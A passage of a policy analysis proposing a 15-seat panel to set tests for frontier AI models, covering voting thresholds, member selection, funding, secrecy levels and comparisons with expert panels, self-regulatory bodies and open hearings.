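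Each recommendation would expire after 12 months unless the panel renewed it, because the science of testing is immature. Nguyen and colleagues warn against certifying a model on a single score, since models soon reach the top score on a benchmark and developers keep changing the models after the test.

### Seats and votes

| Group | Seats (illustrative) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 4 | They know the models, and four seats leave room for companies with different businesses. |
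| Deployers | 1 | They know what happens when a model fails at work, but often share the developers' interest in a quick release. |
| Independent technical experts | 5 | They can check what the developers claim. |
| People a model could harm | 5 | They bear the losses if a test is too weak. |

The number of votes needed to pass a recommendation matters as much as the number of seats.

| Votes needed out of 15 | Can four developers block alone? | Allies they need to block | Allies they need to pass something |
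|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | No | 2 | 6 |
| 12 | Yes | 0 | 8 |

The panel requires ten votes to pass a recommendation, so that passing one takes broad support but the four developers cannot block a stricter test on their own. The 11 other members can pass a recommendation even if one of them disagrees, while the developers need six allies to pass one. If the threshold were 12, the other members could not pass a recommendation without a developer's vote.

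If the deployer sides with the developers, a recommendation passes only if all ten remaining members vote for it, so it could fail because one expert is ill on the day of the vote. Members should therefore have a week to vote in writing. The rule also allows the companies and the experts to outvote all five members who speak for people at risk. Those five would then have to rely on a minority report.

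### The case for more developer seats, and for none

Developers can argue that four seats are too few, because they know most about what a test can measure and how long it takes. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* goes further, arguing that nobody in government can or should work out how to regulate AI, so the industry will have to frame the rules itself. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) adds that lawyers, health care providers and media companies also have interests to protect, and could use a central regulator to slow down a technology that threatens their income. A union representative on the panel might likewise vote for 300 attempts because that would delay a model that could replace the union's members.

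Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. If each had a seat on the 15-member panel, only nine members would come from elsewhere, and the developers could together block any recommendation that needed ten votes. On an 18-member panel that required 12 votes, the other members could pass a recommendation without the developers only if all 12 agreed. A better answer is to let companies without a seat send engineers to explain their tests, so that the panel has their expertise without giving them a vote.

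Critics would give developers no seats. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that Meta's attempts to govern itself seemed intended to forestall government scrutiny. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) warn that weak rules written by industry can do as much harm as no rules, because they legitimise business as usual. A panel that includes developers could legitimise a weak test in the same way.

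A recent episode supports the critics' distrust. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers. The bill would have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models, and critics of the bill doubted that the government could ever meet its conditions for blocking a dangerous model. After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it. But the company did not need a panel seat to circulate the draft, so keeping developers off a panel would not end this kind of influence.

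The government could instead keep the four developers on the panel without votes, as Congress did with tobacco companies. Eight of the other 11 members could then pass a recommendation. This would be safer, and the developers could still speak. The argument for giving developers votes is that they can trade them for changes in wording, which lets the other members ask for something in return, such as better access to a model. That argument is much weaker once the government has a legal right to that access.

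### Choosing the members

Each year, the government would list the companies that qualify as frontier developers. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) suggests starting with any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 calculations, a level only a handful of models reach. This threshold measures the scale of training, not what a model can do, and Ball notes that similar thresholds missed newer "reasoning" models that were plainly at the frontier. The government should therefore also be able to add a company by name. Developers should not control the list, because established companies could use it to keep newcomers off the panel.

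If six companies qualified, they would rotate through the four seats in two-year terms, so each would serve for four of the panel's six years. Thomas prefers elections, which stop a panel from growing with the industry, but with only six voters, each company could vote for itself. At least one seat should go to a company that publishes its models' weights and one to a company that doesn't, because a test can affect the two kinds of company very differently. Foreign developers could submit evidence but would have no seats, partly because their staff could not get security clearances.

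For the expert seats, a scientific academy would draw up a pool of candidates and choose by lot within each field, such as computer security or biology, so that officials could not pick the most agreeable ones. Current employees and paid consultants of developers would be ineligible, but former employees could serve, because few other people have tested these models. Experts would disclose shares, grants, free computing power and any special access to unreleased models. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies grant this access at their own discretion, one release at a time, so a researcher who depends on it has a reason to avoid offending the companies.

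The law would name five groups to represent people at risk: consumer, worker, patient and civil rights organisations, and local emergency services. Each group would disclose its funders and nominate three people, and the government would choose one of them. The panel would pay these members for their time, since their organisations often cannot. Allied governments could send observers without votes, which would make those governments more likely to accept the test results.

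The 11 members who don't come from developers would serve staggered five-year terms, with two or three terms ending each year. A government that filled every vacancy with an ally would have appointed at most nine of the 11 after four years, one short of the ten votes it would need. Officials could remove a member only for a stated cause, such as hiding a financial tie.

### Staff, money and secrets

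The panel would have ten staff, five of them engineers who can check a developer's results. Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for the cost of such an engineer. If the other five cost $200,000 each, the staff would cost $6 million a year. Another $2 million would pay members and fund outside checks. The total of $8 million would be about 8% of the roughly $100 million a year that Fatima Khan says a draft House bill implies for CAISI.

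Few governments pay civil servants $1 million, so the panel might have to borrow engineers from universities or companies. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel warns that a government that borrows expertise without building its own can become more dependent on outsiders. Borrowed engineers should therefore train permanent staff and document their methods. Engineers on loan from a developer should not work on tests that the developer's models must pass.

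Von Knebel also suggests that regulators wait at least two years before joining a company they oversaw. The panel would apply this rule to its permanent staff, although the rule will put off some good candidates. The evidence on such moves is mixed. Von Knebel cites studies in which companies preferred to hire tougher regulators, but also evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of the industry in their last year in office.

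The government would pay for the panel from general taxation and commit the money for all six years, so that neither a developer nor an annoyed minister could threaten its budget. Thomas would fund his regulator with a levy on companies that supply computing power. A compulsory levy is safer than a donation because no single developer could withhold it. But the regulator's income would rise with spending on AI, which would give it a reason to want that spending to grow.

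Nguyen and colleagues recommend setting up three levels of disclosure before the first secret finding arrives. On this panel they would work as follows.

| Level | Example | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Whether a model passed, and how many attempts it had | Everyone |
| Confidential to the company | Records of the attempts and the developer's own tests | Staff, the ten members from outside industry, and the company concerned |
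| Classified | How the model broke into the network | Cleared staff and five cleared members: three experts and two who speak for people at risk |

Rival developers would not see one another's records. Two members who speak for people at risk would have security clearance, so that the experts and the intelligence agencies could not settle a dangerous question among themselves. But these two could not tell the other three what they learned, so some members would have to vote without seeing all the evidence, trusting those who had.

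A developer that wanted to withhold something from the public would give staff the full version, and the panel's chair, always one of the independent experts, would decide within ten days whether it could be withheld. Classified findings would become public after a year unless officials gave the panel a reason to keep them secret. Without this default, officials would have little reason to release anything.

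### Dissent, replies and expiry

Any member could attach a signed minority report of up to five pages. The government would then have 60 days to accept or reject each recommendation in writing, with reasons. According to von Knebel, Peru's telecommunications and energy regulators already do something similar. They publish a table of the comments they received and explain why they accepted or rejected them.

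If the government missed the deadline, existing tests would stay in force and the responsible minister would have to explain the delay to the legislature within 30 days. OpenAI's blueprint has a much weaker default for its own deadline, allowing a developer to release a model if CAISI does not finish evaluating it in time. Fatima Khan objects that the evaluation requirement would then constrain developers least when evaluators are busiest.

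The panel would expire after six years unless the legislature renewed it. Six years is longer than an American presidential term, so a hostile administration could not simply wait for the panel to lapse. Before the renewal vote, outside reviewers would compare the panel's advice on contested issues with their own.

### Three alternatives

The first alternative is a panel of experts without industry ties that consults developers but does not include them as members. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed this for the United Nations in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, a submission from Oxford University. Between 15 and 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government would write an annual report. A separate industry council, including deployers and both large and small developers, would meet them at least three times a year and comment on the draft. A second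 council would represent civil society. The experts' working groups could each include up to three people with outside ties, because some current knowledge exists only inside companies. A council of 40 countries would approve the report and could change its wording only by a two-thirds vote. This design suits a scientific assessment, but setting a test also involves deciding how much risk is acceptable, and scientists have no special authority on that.

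The second is a self-regulatory organisation. In Thomas's version, independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and staff would write the rules and audit developers. Each rule would need a government supervisor's approval. The supervisor could also demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the organisation did not respond adequately. In Ball's looser version, several private bodies would compete to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain protection from some lawsuits.

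Ramzanali and Lenhart argue against relying on such bodies. FINRA, the brokers' regulator that Thomas uses as his model, enforces federal laws that Congress has built up over nearly a century, and there are no equivalent laws for AI. They quote Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, who thinks self-regulation can be a small part of a regulatory system but cannot replace one. They also quote Better Markets, an advocacy group that sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC behind it. Thomas agrees that his full plan needs legislation but would let developers start with a voluntary version, to which Steele's objection applies most strongly.

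The third option has no standing panel. An agency would hold public hearings twice a year on proposed tests, and developers would have to file their test records on a standard form or pay a fine. The agency would hear dangerous details in private. It would also pay consumer groups and academics to prepare evidence, as the Canada Energy Regulator does for non-industry groups. Parts of this would be quick to set up because developers already publish safety reports that could serve as templates.

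### How the designs perform

The table gives a judgment on how each design would cope with five problems.

| Problem | 15-seat panel | Expert panel and developers' council | Self-regulatory organisation | Open hearings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers unite against everyone else | Copes narrowly | Copes well | Copes badly | Depends on the agency |
| Developers split | Copes well | May hide the split | Depends on who wins | Copes well |
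| Developers withhold data | Fails without legal powers | Fails | Copes best | Copes partly |
| The government packs the body | Fails in the third year | Can fail within two years | Holds out longest | Depends on the agency |
| The government ignores the advice | Gets an answer, at least | Fails | Copes partly | Fails |

#### Developers unite

Suppose every developer on the 15-seat panel wants 30 attempts on the water test and every other member wants 300. The 300-attempt test passes by 11 votes to four. If the deployer and one expert side with the developers, it gets only nine votes and fails.

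The expert panel can recommend 300 attempts whatever the developers think, though the developers may add a footnote if their whole council agrees. This panel is the safest design here if the experts know enough to reject a bad technical excuse.

A self-regulatory board with 12 independent members and ten from industry is much easier for developers to win over, because they need only two of the independent members for a majority. Thomas expects rival companies to want each other scrutinised, but their rivalry gives no protection when they agree. He would also require each new independent member to win majority support from the industry members, so a united industry could reject any candidate. The supervisor could still impose its own test, if it had the expertise to write one.

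At a hearing, nobody votes and the agency decides. The developers could submit more technical evidence than the agency can review, and they might fund supposedly independent groups to repeat their arguments.

#### Developers split

Suppose the developers disagree about how to test models with published weights, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Companies that keep their weights private want testers to remove those safeguards before testing. Companies that publish their weights object that their models would then fail a test that models with private weights pass.

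Both sides sit on the 15-seat panel and can answer each other in front of the experts. Open hearings allow this almost as well, although companies may hold back evidence that would reveal trade secrets. Under the Oxford proposal, the industry council can add a footnote only if its members are unanimous. The experts are supposed to include every credible position in their report, but they might not give the losing company's reasons in full. In a self-regulatory organisation, the larger group of companies could use the test to burden its rivals. Thomas avoids some of this risk by leaving the rules for open-weight models to the supervisor.

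#### Developers withhold data

Suppose a developer runs the water test 500 times in private and its model breaks in six times. The developer then gives the panel only 30 of those runs, all of them failed break-ins. The 15-seat panel would have no way to know that other attempts had succeeded. The expert panel would have the same problem, and even less contact with people who might mention the other 470 runs.

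A self-regulatory organisation with compulsory membership could send auditors into its member companies. Ball argues that developers would also be more open with a private body, because they fear that a government regulator would use the information against them. But the auditors will look only for what the organisation's board tells them to, and the developers help choose that board.

Compulsory disclosure would reveal the missing runs if the law covered internal tests, but it would also give developers a reason to avoid tests that might embarrass them. The law should therefore specify some tests that every developer must run, and let government testers repeat them. A government that sets up the 15-seat panel should pass this law first. Until then, it could follow Nguyen and colleagues and sign agreements that tie a developer's funding of shared tools to access to its models, so that the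 developer could not quietly withdraw either.

#### The government packs the panel

Staggered terms give the 15-seat panel limited protection from a government that wants weak tests. Such a government can count on the four developers' votes, so it needs only six other allies to win every vote, and it could appoint them by the end of its third year. It could block new tests sooner, because that takes two allies besides the developers. Nominations by outside groups and the experts' lottery make allies harder to find, but the government could pressure the academy.

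Morse and colleagues propose renewable two-year terms for their experts, so a national government that copied this design could replace all of them in two years. At the UN, the 40 countries must approve appointments, but a national government would have no such check unless its legislature provided one.

Thomas's board is the hardest to pack because only the board can remove its members. But a president who controls the supervisor can veto new candidates and refuse to approve rules. According to the Cato Institute (2026), the private bodies that regulate securities kept their staff and daily work while the SEC gradually took more control over their rules. An open hearing has no seats to pack, but the official who decides may answer to the same president.

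#### The government ignores the panel

The 15-seat panel can require the government to explain why it prefers 30 attempts to 300, but not to change its decision. The expert panel has no right even to a reply, though a legislature could easily add one. A self-regulatory organisation can write the test itself, but the test takes effect only after the supervisor approves it. Hearings are the easiest to ignore, because an agency that never proposes a rule has no rule to defend in court.

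A legislature could go further and let the panel's test take effect whenever the government missed its deadline to respond. That would prevent ministers from blocking advice by staying silent. But the panel would then be making rules, and four companies would be voting on tests that bind themselves and their rivals.
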